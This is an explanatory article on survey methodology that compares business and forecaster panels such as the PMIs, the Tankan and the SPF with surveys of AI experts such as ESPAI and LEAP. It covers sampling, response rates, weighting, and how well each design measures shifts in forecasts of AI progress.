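# Recurring economic sentiment surveys and the tracking of expert beliefs about AI progress

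## Business surveys, forecaster panels and surveys of AI experts

An economic sentiment survey is a short questionnaire that an institution repeats at regular intervals, with nearly the same questions, to learn how business is going and where people expect it to go. The institution summarizes the answers in a few numbers and publishes them, often weeks before official statistics for the same period come out. Governments, central banks and investors use these numbers to spot turning points in the economy early. The best known are the purchasing managers' indices (PMIs), published monthly for more than 40 countries, and the Tankan, the Bank of Japan's quarterly survey of business conditions. Some of these series go back more than half a century.

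Surveys of experts on artificial intelligence (AI) are newer and less regular than economic surveys. Their organisers ask researchers when machines will match people at various tasks, and how good or bad the outcome is likely to be. For decades these surveys were mostly one-off polls. Since 2016 one research group has repeated its questionnaire several times, and since June 2025 another has surveyed the same experts every month, so the AI surveys are now similar enough to the economic ones for a useful comparison. In both fields, a wave is one round of a repeated survey, and a panel is a group of respondents who answer again in later waves.

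### Firms reporting on themselves

The Institute for Supply Management (ISM), an American association for people who buy materials and services for companies, has run its survey since 1931, with a pause during the Second World War. According to the method notes in ISM's *Manufacturing PMI® at 53.3%* (2026), the association writes early each month to a panel of purchasing and supply executives, with industries represented according to their contribution to GDP. The executives report whether new orders, production, employment, inventories, prices and several other items in their own firm's US operations are higher than, the same as or lower than in the previous month. Most reply late in the month, when they have seen nearly all of it, and ISM normally publishes the results on the first business day of the next month. In June 2026, 22.3 percent reported higher new orders, 64.3 percent the same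 and 13.4 percent lower. ISM turns such shares into diffusion indices, on which 50 means that increases and decreases balance, and averages five of them into the headline figure, which was 53.3 that month.

Most PMIs outside the US come from the financial data company S&P Global, which sends monthly questionnaires to firms in over 40 countries. It ran 70 panels with just over 28,000 firms in total, all of which had agreed to send data every month (S&P Global, 2024). Each panel covers manufacturing, services, construction or, in a few cases, a whole economy. S&P Global also runs a panel of around 600 American manufacturers, with data since May 2007. The US therefore has two manufacturing PMIs, from two groups of firms that answer nearly the same question, and the two do not always agree.

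The Tankan (short for the Japanese for "short-term economic observation survey") is broader in scope. *Revisions to the Tankan survey* (Kaido, 2017) traces it to a Japanese survey that started in 1957 and was modelled on the one run by the ifo Institute in Munich. According to a Japanese-language profile of the Tankan, *全国企業短期経済観測調査*, the Bank of Japan began a separate survey of smaller firms in 1960, expanded it in 1974 to include larger firms and more industries, and dropped the old survey of major companies in 2004. The bank's *短観（概要）* (2025) reports that 99.4 percent of the 8,870 firms in the sample replied to the 206th wave, held in September 2025.

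Every quarter these firms judge their business conditions, stocks, staffing and banks' willingness to lend. They also report sales, profits and investment, and give an outlook for the next quarter. The headline balance is the share of firms reporting good conditions minus the share reporting bad ones. For March 2026, Jiji Press' *Japan Big Maker Sentiment Improves for 4th Straight Quarter* (2026) gave a balance of +17 among large manufacturers for current conditions and +14 for the outlook toward June.

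The German original, the ifo Institute's business survey, has run monthly since 1949 (ifo Institute, *The ifo Business Survey*). It now receives about 9,000 responses a month from manufacturing, services, construction and trade (ifo Institute, *ifo Business Climate Index for Germany*). Firms describe their situation as good, satisfactory or poor and give their expectations for the next six months. ISM asks how things have changed since last month, while ifo asks how they are now, so a firm in a long and stable slump would tick "same" for ISM and "poor" for ifo.

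### Forecasters reporting expectations

Surveys of financial analysts and professional economists ask about the wider economy rather than the respondent's own company. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, has polled financial analysts every month since December 1991. Up to about 350 analysts at banks, insurers and the finance departments of large companies rate the current state of the German economy and say whether they expect it to be better, the same or worse in six months. They also give their expectations for other economies, inflation, interest rates and share prices. ZEW's main indicator is the percentage of optimists minus the percentage of pessimists. The financial press usually reports it beside the ifo index, although ifo asks companies about their own business.

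The Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) collects numerical forecasts instead of directions of change. The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research started it in 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over in 1990. Each quarter a few dozen forecasters from banks, consultancies and universities forecast growth, unemployment, inflation and other quantities for the coming quarters and years. For some quantities they also assign probabilities to ranges, such as inflation between 2 and 2.5 percent. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the individual answers under identification numbers, so anyone can follow an anonymous forecaster across surveys. The European Central Bank has run a similar quarterly survey for the euro area since 1999.

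### AI experts

The earliest known poll on the future of AI dates from 1972, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to reach computing with adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint the few results he published in 1973: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, which would fit a count of people among the 67 better. Michie also asked about the danger of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought it negligible, and most of the rest thought it substantial.

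A few small polls followed much later, mostly at conferences. At a 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, 41 percent of 123 respondents put full machine simulation of human intelligence more than fifty years away, and another 41 percent answered "never". Other organisers polled 21 people at a conference in 2009 and 35 at another in 2011, and each poll used different wording and surveyed a different group.

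In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The questionnaire introduced the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of HLMI. The overall median for 50 percent was 2040, largely because of the artificial general intelligence group, whose median was also 2040. The medians of the other three groups ranged from 2048 to 2050. Müller and Bostrom kept their wording close to that of earlier polls to see whether answers changed over time, and they thought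 their questionnaire might be worth repeating.

The research group AI Impacts has since run a larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents are researchers who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 of them answered at least one question in the third wave. Almost all of that wave's questions matched those of 2016 and 2022. Each respondent gets only a random selection of the questions, so most questions have far fewer answers than the survey has respondents. The questions cover when AI will be able to do dozens of specific tasks, how HLMI will affect humanity in the long run, how much priority safety research deserves and how likely human extinction is. ESPAI uses the term HLMI but defines it more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did,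 requiring machines to do every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest equivalent in AI to a recurring economic survey. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it monthly for three years. The initial panel had about 340 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, people who have been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the American public. Many of the questions concern measurable quantities at a stated date. For example, one question was about the share of US work hours in 2030 that workers will do with the help of generative AI. The experts' median forecast was 18 percent, compared with a baseline of about 4 percent in late 2024. Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing,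 and they wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three waves.

Monthly surveys are attractive in a field that moves this fast. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, that annual assessments will come too late if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. But while ISM asks the same questions every month for its PMI, LEAP changes subject between waves. Its first three waves covered general progress, scientific discovery and social adoption in turn, and the institute scheduled nine further subjects for the waves after that, from robotics to AI safety. It planned to ask the panel many of the questions again, so the gap between two readings of one question is longer than a month and may vary from question to question.

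### Three ways to repeat a survey

ESPAI asks the same questions of different respondents in each wave, while LEAP returns to the same respondents. To see why this matters, suppose an institute wants to know whether AI researchers have become more confident that machines will reach some milestone by 2040. Between two waves of its survey, every researcher in the world raises her probability by exactly 5 percentage points. In the first wave, four researchers, A to D, answer 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, a mean of 50. The institute can run the second wave in three ways.

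| Design | Who answers in wave 2, and what (%) | Mean in wave 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cross-section | four new people: 35, 55, 75, 95 | 65 | +15 |
| Fixed panel | A 25, B 45, C 65, D 85 | 55 | +5 |
| Rotating panel | B 45, C 65, D 85, and a newcomer, E, 45 | 60 | +10 |

In a repeated cross-section the institute draws a new sample each time. Here it happened to draw four people who were already more confident, which accounts for 10 of the 15 points, and the institute could not tell this from the data. A fixed panel gives the right answer because it compares each person with her own earlier response. Its weakness appears later, when members drop out and newcomers to the field are not represented. A rotating panel replaces a planned share of its members at each wave, here one in four. Its overall mean is also misleading, but the institute can recover the 5 points by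 comparing only the matched respondents, B, C and D, who answered both times. The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations uses a rotating panel in which each household stays for up to twelve months and is then replaced.

ESPAI's large samples reduce random sampling error, but they do not correct for changes in the sampling frame, the list from which an organiser invites respondents. AI Impacts recruited from twice as many venues in 2023 as in 2022. Between those two waves, the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. Because the two groups of respondents were different, this comparison alone cannot show how much of the 13-year shift came from researchers changing their minds.

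Nearly all the economic surveys use panels, though few keep them strictly fixed. Kaido describes the Tankan as "basically" a panel. The Bank of Japan adds firms when statistical accuracy declines and revises the whole sample when new business census data arrive, as it did for the March 2026 wave.

### Reporting and forecasting

Most of a PMI's strengths depend on purchasing managers reporting what has already happened at their own firms, such as a rise in new orders, which they can check in the order book. An AI expert who puts a 50 percent chance on HLMI by 2047 is instead estimating an event that nobody has observed.

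One reason is that each manager knows something nobody else on the panel knows. When the panel mirrors the structure of the industry, the managers' answers add up to a rough count of what the industry did. AI experts, by contrast, mostly read the same papers and look at the same test results, so surveying more of them helps measure expert opinion but adds little new evidence about the future. Staff at the leading AI companies, some of whom are on LEAP's panel, are a partial exception because they see models before release.

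Economic surveys can also be checked quickly against measured outcomes. ISM has found, for instance, that a new orders index above 51.9 generally goes with a rise in the Census Bureau's figures for manufacturing orders. No comparable official series exists for the arrival of HLMI. A fall in the new orders index means that orders have weakened at actual firms, whereas a median AI forecast can move by a decade without any change in the world.

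Surveys differ in whether they ask for reports or forecasts, and a single questionnaire can ask for both. Wohlrabe's *ifo Business Climate in Germany* describes the ifo questionnaire as having blocks on the present situation, the previous month, the next three months and the next six months. The Tankan's outlook question also asks for a forecast, though only about the firm's own affairs. Since 2014 the Bank of Japan has also asked firms what they expect to happen to prices in general, a subject on which a machine-tool maker, for example, has little inside knowledge.

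ZEW and the SPF are closer models for surveys of AI experts than the PMI is, because their respondents are outsiders who use largely public evidence to forecast an economy they do not control. The SPF is the closer of the two to LEAP, because its forecasters give numbers and probabilities that can be checked against later data. But an SPF forecaster learns within months how the quarter turned out, while someone who predicts a year for HLMI may wait decades. LEAP's questions about 2030 shorten that wait, and the Forecasting Research Institute included several questions due to resolve by the end of 2025.

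AI researchers could also answer PMI-style questions. Sarma and colleagues list researchers' assessments of how much AI assists their work among the indicators worth tracking at high frequency. A monthly survey could ask researchers whether AI had done more, the same or less of their coding than the month before. Like purchasing managers, they would be reporting what they observe directly in their work.

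## How panels are recruited and kept in place

Organisers of purchasing managers' surveys have to find respondents, persuade them to reply and keep them replying for years, and so do organisers of expert surveys. Both begin with a sampling frame. A central bank can take its frame from a census of businesses, but no government keeps a register of people who understand AI.

### Drawing firms from a census

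According to Shiotani, a Bank of Japan staff member, the Bank draws the Tankan's firms at random from the government's Economic Census. Only firms with at least 20 million yen of capital are eligible. About 210,000 firms were eligible in 2017, and the Bank surveyed roughly one in twenty.

The Bank sorts the firms into groups, or strata, and draws from each one separately, because a plain random draw of the same size would pick up thousands of small builders and shops and miss most of the large carmakers. Yuki U. (2019), also writing for the Bank, explains that 31 industries and three size classes make 93 strata, which the Bank splits further until it has 300 to 400. The sampling error then depends only on how much firms differ within a stratum, so a handful is enough where they are nearly alike. A stratum in which the Bank surveys every firm adds no sampling error.

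In each size class, the Bank wants the standard error of its sales estimate to stay within 3 percent for manufacturers and 5 percent for other firms. When it tested strata based on sales instead of number of employees, the error for large non-manufacturers fell from 3.0 to 1.3 percent, according to Kaido. The Bank planned to use such gains to survey fewer firms, and the sample has since shrunk from more than 10,600 to 8,870. The Bank has no accuracy target for the business conditions balance, which is the figure that makes the headlines.

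PMI panels are made up of volunteers, with no comparable random draw. They mirror the mix of industries, and S&P Global also accounts for the size of firms' workforces. If firms in trouble are less willing to commit to replying every month, the results will be too optimistic even if the industry mix is perfect.

### Getting firms to reply

Firms have no legal obligation to answer the Tankan, but 99.4 percent did in both September 2017 and September 2025. In March 2011, the month of the great earthquake and tsunami, 95.6 percent replied.

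The Bank gets these rates by persistently following up with firms. According to Kaido, it sets an official deadline two weeks before the real one and sends reminder postcards. Temporary staff twice call the firms that have not answered. The Bank's own employees then keep calling the remaining firms and "negotiate with them patiently". The response rate climbs from 60 percent to 80, then 95, then 99. The Bank also drops questions that take firms more effort than the answers are worth, as it did in 2014 with personnel expenses and depreciation. Kaido adds that firms answer partly because the Tankan is famous, and that its high response rate helps to keep it famous.

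Response rates for other Japanese surveys have fallen over the same years. The government's quarterly survey of larger companies had a response rate of 82.5 percent in September 2017. The Cabinet Office's *Business Outlook Survey* (2026) reports 76.6 percent for May 2026. The Japan Finance Corporation (JFC), a state-owned lender, surveys 10,000 of its smallest business customers every quarter. The survey's response rate was 64.2 percent in 2017 and 57.6 percent in March 2026, according to JFC (2026). Kaido lists response rates of about 75 percent for ifo's survey of German industry and about 25 percent for the Confederation of British Industry's survey.

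The lower the response rate, the more the people who did not reply could have changed the result. In September 2025, 99.1 percent of large firms in the Bank of Japan's survey replied, and the balance for large manufacturers was +14. If every firm that did not reply had reported unfavourable business conditions, the balance would have been about one point lower. In a survey with a 15 percent response rate where half of the respondents hold some opinion, the share among everyone invited could be anything from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. Nobody expects either extreme, but the data alone cannot narrow the range, so the organiser has to consider why people did not reply.

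### Replacing firms without breaking the series

Even a panel with almost no refusals becomes less representative over time, as firms go bankrupt or merge and new ones appear that were not in the census. Between redraws, the Bank checks its sample every year and adds firms as needed. It used to redraw the sample only about every four years, with the new census data, so a fairly large part of the panel changed at once. Yuki U. reports that the Bank wanted to redraw more often, using an annual business register, partly to include foreign firms entering the Japanese market.

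Redrawing the sample can change the balance even when no firm has changed its answer, so the Bank calculates one wave for both the old and new samples. For December 2025, it first published balances of +15 for large manufacturers and +34 for large non-manufacturers, according to the futures exchange CME Group. Before the March 2026 wave, it restated these for the new sample as +16 and +36, according to *日銀短観（2026年3月調査）予測* (2026), a preview of that wave by the research firm MURC. The balances for small firms also rose, from +6 to +7 in manufacturing and from +15 to +17 in non-manufacturing.

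The March balances were +17 for large manufacturers and +36 for large non-manufacturers, both two points higher than the December figures as first published. On the new sample, manufacturers gained one point and non-manufacturers none, which is how Jiji Press reported it.

Two points is a small distortion, but Koichi Fujishiro of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, who puts the interval between redraws at two to three years, found that some industry balances were very different even though the headline balances changed little. This is unsurprising because the industry samples are small. The September 2025 sample had 910 large manufacturers in 17 industries, an average of about 54 in each. If one of 54 firms is replaced by another that answers "bad" instead of "good", the industry's balance falls by almost four points.

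### Who counts as an AI expert

Organisers of AI surveys have no register of experts to draw from, so they have to define "expert" themselves. ESPAI selects people by publication. For the 2022 wave, its organisers wrote to authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they widened the frame to five conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they wrote to every author whose contact details they could find, about 20,000 people, and did not pick out anyone as especially knowledgeable.

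That rule is easy to check and hard to make exceptions to. It also treats a doctoral student with one accepted paper the same as the head of a laboratory, and it leaves out engineers at companies that publish little. The organisers could make the 2023 results more comparable with 2022 by reporting a separate result for authors from the two venues used in 2022, who are still in the wider frame. This would be similar to the Bank of Japan's restated figures.

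LEAP aims at prominence instead. Its organisers wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, and Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set out how they found them in four fields:

- **Computer science:** the most cited authors in AI, with separate places for people early in their careers, and the lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two conferences.
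- **Economics:** the most cited authors on technology and growth, and members of a standing panel of prominent American economists.
- **Industry:** core contributors to the models of leading AI labs, and technical staff of AI companies that had raised at least 500 million dollars.
- **Policy:** five researchers, picked at random, from each of 62 think tanks or programmes within them.

The organizers added people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the most influential figures in AI and asked invitees to recommend others. Each invitee could name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible guard against invitees recommending only their friends. The referrals led to 172 more invitations.

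The search for cited computer scientists covered papers on mineral prospecting and solar radiation forecasting, so a leading author in those areas could qualify as an AI expert. For the well-funded companies, the organisers wanted 550 names but found 370, because they relied on a commercial database. Firms that keep their staff out of public view are therefore harder to represent, and some of them may employ the best-informed people.

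LEAP gives each field a quarter of the weight in its expert results, although 36 percent of those invited came from industry and only 16 percent from policy. A PMI organiser can base the weight of the chemicals industry on its share of GDP, but there is no equivalent statistic for how much economists should count in expert opinion about AI.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) grouped experts differently from LEAP in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, though five of them had also worked on LEAP. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers who work on AI, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. These groups cover three of LEAP's four expert fields, but computer scientists have no separate group. The median respondent in each of the five groups expected economic growth of 2.5 percent a year, so the choice of experts made no difference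 to the median on that question. LEAP also found only small differences between its four fields. The choice of experts may matter more for other questions, and especially for the small groups with access to unreleased models.

### Invitations and silence

AI Impacts puts the response rate for ESPAI's 2023 wave at 15 percent. The organisers announced the survey in advance, sent many reminders and paid participants about 50 dollars for roughly 15 minutes' work. They compare their rate with the 4 percent achieved by a similar survey of AI researchers. They also cite an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26 percent but an expected rate of around 10 percent for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

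The sharpest dispute about the survey concerns the 85 percent of invited researchers who did not respond. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about AI were more willing to take part, which would inflate the survey's estimates of catastrophic risk. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that few people left once they saw the questions. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions answered none, and 95 percent of those who answered at least one reached the end. On average, 96 percent of the people shown a question answered it.

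These figures rule out one version of the complaint, that sceptics quit the survey halfway, but they show much less about people who never opened the email. AI Impacts has better evidence on that group. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal". Respondents who had thought about it little or very little gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5 percent, so a small group of committed worriers is very unlikely to have produced that figure.

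Other kinds of selection remain possible. People who have barely considered the subject but still fill in a questionnaire may differ from colleagues who delete the invitation, perhaps because they think such forecasts are worthless. AI Impacts knows of a few people who declined because of their views. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up about a tenth of non-respondents, but AI Impacts thinks that unlikely.

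Where it could compare the two groups directly, it found modest distortions in both directions. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84 percent as likely to reply. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave higher risks, so their lower response rate would make the survey's timelines too long and its risk estimates too low.

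### Holding on to experts

LEAP asks for much more than one reply, so recruitment was harder. Its organisers started with a list of 1,773 people and had to widen it to 4,013 to get enough participants. Of those, 280 completed at least one of the first three waves. The other 59 of the 339 experts presumably came through other routes, such as recommendations.

| Field | People in the widened frame | Completed at least one wave | Share |
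|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

People on the policy list were three times as likely to take part as people on the industry list. Several panel members, including some from industry, skip questions because they have inside information. As a result, the experts best placed to report on their own firms, as purchasing managers do in economic surveys, sometimes cannot answer.

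LEAP pays experts 2,000 dollars for a year of about twelve surveys, or 167 dollars each. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, so the hourly rate is about 227 dollars, close to ESPAI's. Superforecasters get half as much per survey and spend twice as long. The organisers also offer prizes for accurate forecasts and for the best written explanations. Low effort seems to be rare among the experts, since the organisers excluded only two for rushing through the surveys with hardly any explanation, compared with 35 members of the public.

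Completions by experts fell by 23 percent from Wave 1 to Wave 2, and by 4 percent from Wave 2 to Wave 3, as one would expect if people who had signed up out of curiosity left first. If completions kept falling by 4 percent a month through all 36 planned waves, fewer than a fifth of Wave 1's number would remain at the end. The actual decline will probably be smaller, since losses may go on slowing and members who miss one wave can return for the next. From Wave 2 to Wave 3, completions fell by 1.7 percent among economists and by 7.2 percent among policy specialists, the group that had been most willing to join.

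### Repairing the sample with weights

The people who joined LEAP differed from those it invited. The largest gap was in the share with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, and in which many people regard AI as a grave risk. People with such ties, broadly defined, made up 14 percent of invitees but 28 percent of respondents. Staff of top AI labs made up 18 percent of invitees but 8 percent of respondents. Respondents were also a little younger, averaging 37 years old compared with 40 for invitees.

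Murphy and colleagues correct for this by raking, a method common in opinion polling. The organiser gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights for one trait at a time until the weighted sample matches the frame on every trait.

A sample of 100 respondents with LEAP's two largest gaps would include 28 people with ties to Effective Altruism (EA) and 8 who work at a top lab, against targets of 14 and 18. This example assumes that four people belong to both groups. The organiser first multiplies the weights of everyone with EA ties by 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else's by 86/72, or 1.19. The EA share is now right, but lab staff make up only 6.8% of the weighted sample. She then multiplies the weights of lab staff by 18/6.8 and everyone else's by 82/93.2, which corrects the lab share but raises the EA share to 15.9%. She repeats the two adjustments until the weights settle, which takes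 a few rounds.

| Group | Respondents | After matching EA share | After matching lab share | Settled total | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties, top lab | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.19 |
| EA ties, elsewhere | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.38 |
| No EA ties, top lab | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.31 |
| Neither | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.07 |

In a hypothetical survey, everyone with EA ties puts the chance of some AI milestone at 50 percent, lab staff without EA ties put it at 40 percent, and everyone else puts it at 30 percent. The raw average is 36 percent and the raked average is 34 percent.

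Raking assumes that the people who answered resemble those in their group who did not. Suppose that lab staff without EA ties would average 60 if all of them replied, and that the four who did reply happened to be the doubtful ones. The average for the whole frame would then be about 37. The raw figure is off by one point and the raked figure by almost three, because raking has more than tripled the weight of four untypical people. Unequal weights also reduce precision. By the usual approximation, these 100 raked answers give about as much precision as 76 equally weighted ones.

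In LEAP's first wave, raking lowered the share of EA-affiliated respondents to 12 percent and raised the share of lab staff to 16 percent, but the headline forecasts hardly changed. This is good evidence that EA ties and lab employment had little to do with the answers, at least among those who replied. It is weaker evidence about non-response in general, because the organisers can rake only on traits they know for both invitees and respondents, such as employer and age. They can't adjust for whether invitees think the survey is worthwhile.

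LEAP's raking targets will also become outdated. They come from its first list of invitees, which dates from 2025, and some of the companies and think tanks on it may matter much less by the end of a three-year run. Recruiting from an updated list would help, but it would disturb the series, as adding new firms disturbs the Tankan. The Bank of Japan's remedy would also work here. LEAP could survey the old and new members in the same wave and publish both results.

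## Measuring change by asking the same people again

Keeping the same experts on a panel for years takes more money and effort than inviting new people to each wave. The main benefit is precision. When the same people answer twice, their lasting disagreements cancel out in the comparison, so the survey can detect a much smaller shift in opinion.

### The error in a measured change

Suppose n people answer a question in each of two waves, and the variance of their answers, a measure of how widely they disagree, is σ² both times. The average of each wave then has a sampling variance of σ²/n. If nobody takes part in both waves, the two sampling errors are independent and their variances add, so the difference between the averages has a variance of 2σ²/n.

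Now let a share P of the respondents answer in both waves, and let ρ be the correlation between a person's two answers. A sample that happens to contain too many optimists in the first wave will still contain most of them in the second, and their optimism cancels when the organiser subtracts one average from the other. Each of the nP people who answer twice contributes a covariance of ρσ², so the covariance of the two averages is nPρσ²/n², or Pρσ²/n. The variance of the difference falls by twice that amount:

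variance of the change = σ²/n + σ²/n − 2Pρσ²/n = (2σ²/n)(1 − Pρ)

Answers to a LEAP question suggest a realistic value for σ. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. Murphy and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts answered above 81 percent and another quarter below 30. Answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of 29 points, so 30 is a reasonable value for σ. With 300 respondents per wave, 2σ²/n is then 6.

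We assume that ρ is 0.8. If all respondents are new (P = 0), the variance of the change is 6 and its standard error is 2.4 points. If half of them are asked twice (P = 0.5), the variance is 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and the standard error is 1.9 points. If the panel is fixed (P = 1), the variance is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and the standard error is 1.1 points.

By the usual convention, a survey can detect a change if it has an 80 percent chance of finding it at the 5 percent significance level, which requires a change of about 2.8 standard errors. The table gives the smallest detectable change, in percentage points, for three values of ρ.

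| Share asked twice | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (P = 0) | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Half (P = 0.5) | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| All (P = 1) | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

If the same people's answers in two waves have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, a fixed panel of 300 measures change as precisely as two separate samples of 1,500 people each. Few fields have 1,500 experts willing to answer, so a panel may be the only way for a survey of specialists to detect a shift of three or four points.

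Partial overlap seems to help little in the middle row, partly because that row compares the averages of everyone who answered. An organiser who keeps only the 150 people who answered both times gets a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 from all 300. Dropping the other answers improves the estimate because they add mostly noise. This happens whenever ρ is greater than 1/(1 + P), which is two thirds when half the respondents overlap. Combining the two groups with the best possible weights lowers the standard error slightly further, to 1.4.

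A fixed panel is worse than two separate samples for estimating the average level of opinion over both waves, because the second wave repeats the sampling error of the first. The variance of that average is (σ²/2n)(1 + Pρ), which in this example gives a standard error of 1.6 points for the fixed panel and 1.2 for two separate samples.

### How often to ask

The correlation ρ falls as the gap between waves grows, because people's views drift apart. Even over a short gap it stays below 1, because someone who has not changed her mind may still say 40 percent one month and 45 the next. Very frequent surveys therefore make real change hard to detect, since this noise remains while views have had little time to change.

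Suppose that expert opinion rises by half a point a month, and that ρ starts at 0.9 and falls by 0.01 with each month between waves. After one month, opinion has risen by half a point, and the standard error for a fixed panel of 300 is 0.8. After six months, opinion has risen by three points and the smallest detectable change is 2.7, so the rise is just detectable. With new respondents in each wave, the organiser would have to wait about fourteen months to detect the rise.

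Two waves a year are probably enough for slow-moving questions, such as the long-run effects of AI. Monthly waves are worthwhile when opinion may jump, for example after the release of a much stronger model, because the same panel could detect a shift of about 2.3 points within a month. They also help to date a shift. LEAP therefore uses its panel sensibly by changing subject from month to month and returning to questions later.

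Purchasing managers can usefully answer the same question every month because it is about change, such as whether new orders are higher than last month. Each manager compares her firm with itself, so lasting differences between large and small firms do not enter the data. When a survey asks for a level, such as a probability, the organiser has to calculate the change and needs the same people in both waves to do it well.

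### When the membership changes

The formula assumes that the people who leave and the people who replace them differ only by chance. If they differ systematically, the resulting error doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

Engelberg, Manski and Williams document this problem in the SPF, whose members come and go, in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts* (2011). They warn against the common practice of reading the SPF's average forecasts as a time series, because the average "conflates" changes in individual forecasters' expectations with changes in who is on the panel.

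The two parts are easy to separate on paper:

change in the average = P × (change among those who stay) + (1 − P) × (average of those who join − average of those who left)

Suppose 10 members of a 40-person panel of forecasters leave and 10 new ones join. The 30 who stay raise their average inflation forecast from 2.4 to 2.6 percent. The 10 who leave had an average forecast of 3.0 percent, and the 10 who join have an average of 2.0 percent. The panel's average falls from 2.55 to 2.45 percent even though the returning forecasters raised their forecasts. Their revisions added 0.15 percentage points to the average, and turnover subtracted 0.25.

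Analysts could try to correct for forecasters leaving a survey if they knew why they left, but usually nobody knows. A bank may close its economics department in a recession, or a forecaster may skip the quarters in which she feels least sure. Either would make participation depend on what the survey measures. Engelberg and colleagues therefore recommend following individual forecasters over time. If an analyst wants an average for simplicity, they advise using a sub-panel whose members stay the same. Both are possible with the SPF because it publishes forecasters' identification numbers.

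A fixed sub-panel shrinks with every wave, and after ten years few of its original members may be left. One solution is to compare each wave only with the next, using the people who answered both, and add up the changes. Each comparison then uses a large group, but the errors accumulate from one comparison to the next.

Even with a fixed panel, a change in the average doesn't show how many people changed their answers. A rise of 0.2 may mean that everyone moved up by 0.2 or that one person in five moved up by a full point, and distinguishing these cases requires the individual answers.

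Some readers also want to know how turnover affects opinion among AI researchers. The field has grown quickly, and if newcomers expect faster progress than the people they join, opinion in the field shifts even if nobody changes their mind. A repeated cross-section captures this shift, which a fixed panel would miss. A good survey would report it separately from changes of mind, because a change of mind suggests that researchers have seen new evidence and a change of membership need not.

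### Thirteen years in one wave

The best-known series on expert expectations of AI is ESPAI's combined date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 waves, set out the three results:

| Wave | Answers | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 (before data cleaning) | 2025 | 2061 |
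| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |

The organisers calculate the combined date by fitting a probability curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years in just over a year.

The one-year move is too small to mean anything. AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059. In the preprint of the same article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say that small changes in code and data cleaning caused the revision to 2060. Processing the same answers slightly differently moved the date by one year, as much as six years of progress had.

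The thirteen-year shift is far too large to be random sampling error. The organisers tested it on the half of respondents who had named the year for a given probability, while the other half had given probabilities for set years. After they trimmed the most extreme answers, the average time to a 50 percent chance was 12.5 years shorter in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. This test accounts for random sampling error, but it assumes that both waves sampled the same kind of people.

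Because the 2023 wave drew on more publication venues, the organisers checked whether the new ones had brought in researchers with different views. They compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two original conferences, with those who had not. The 50 percent dates for HLMI differed by about a quarter of a year. The gap was 6.3 years for a related question about the automation of all occupations, but the combined date for that question had moved 48 years earlier. The wider range of venues therefore explains little of the shift in either forecast.

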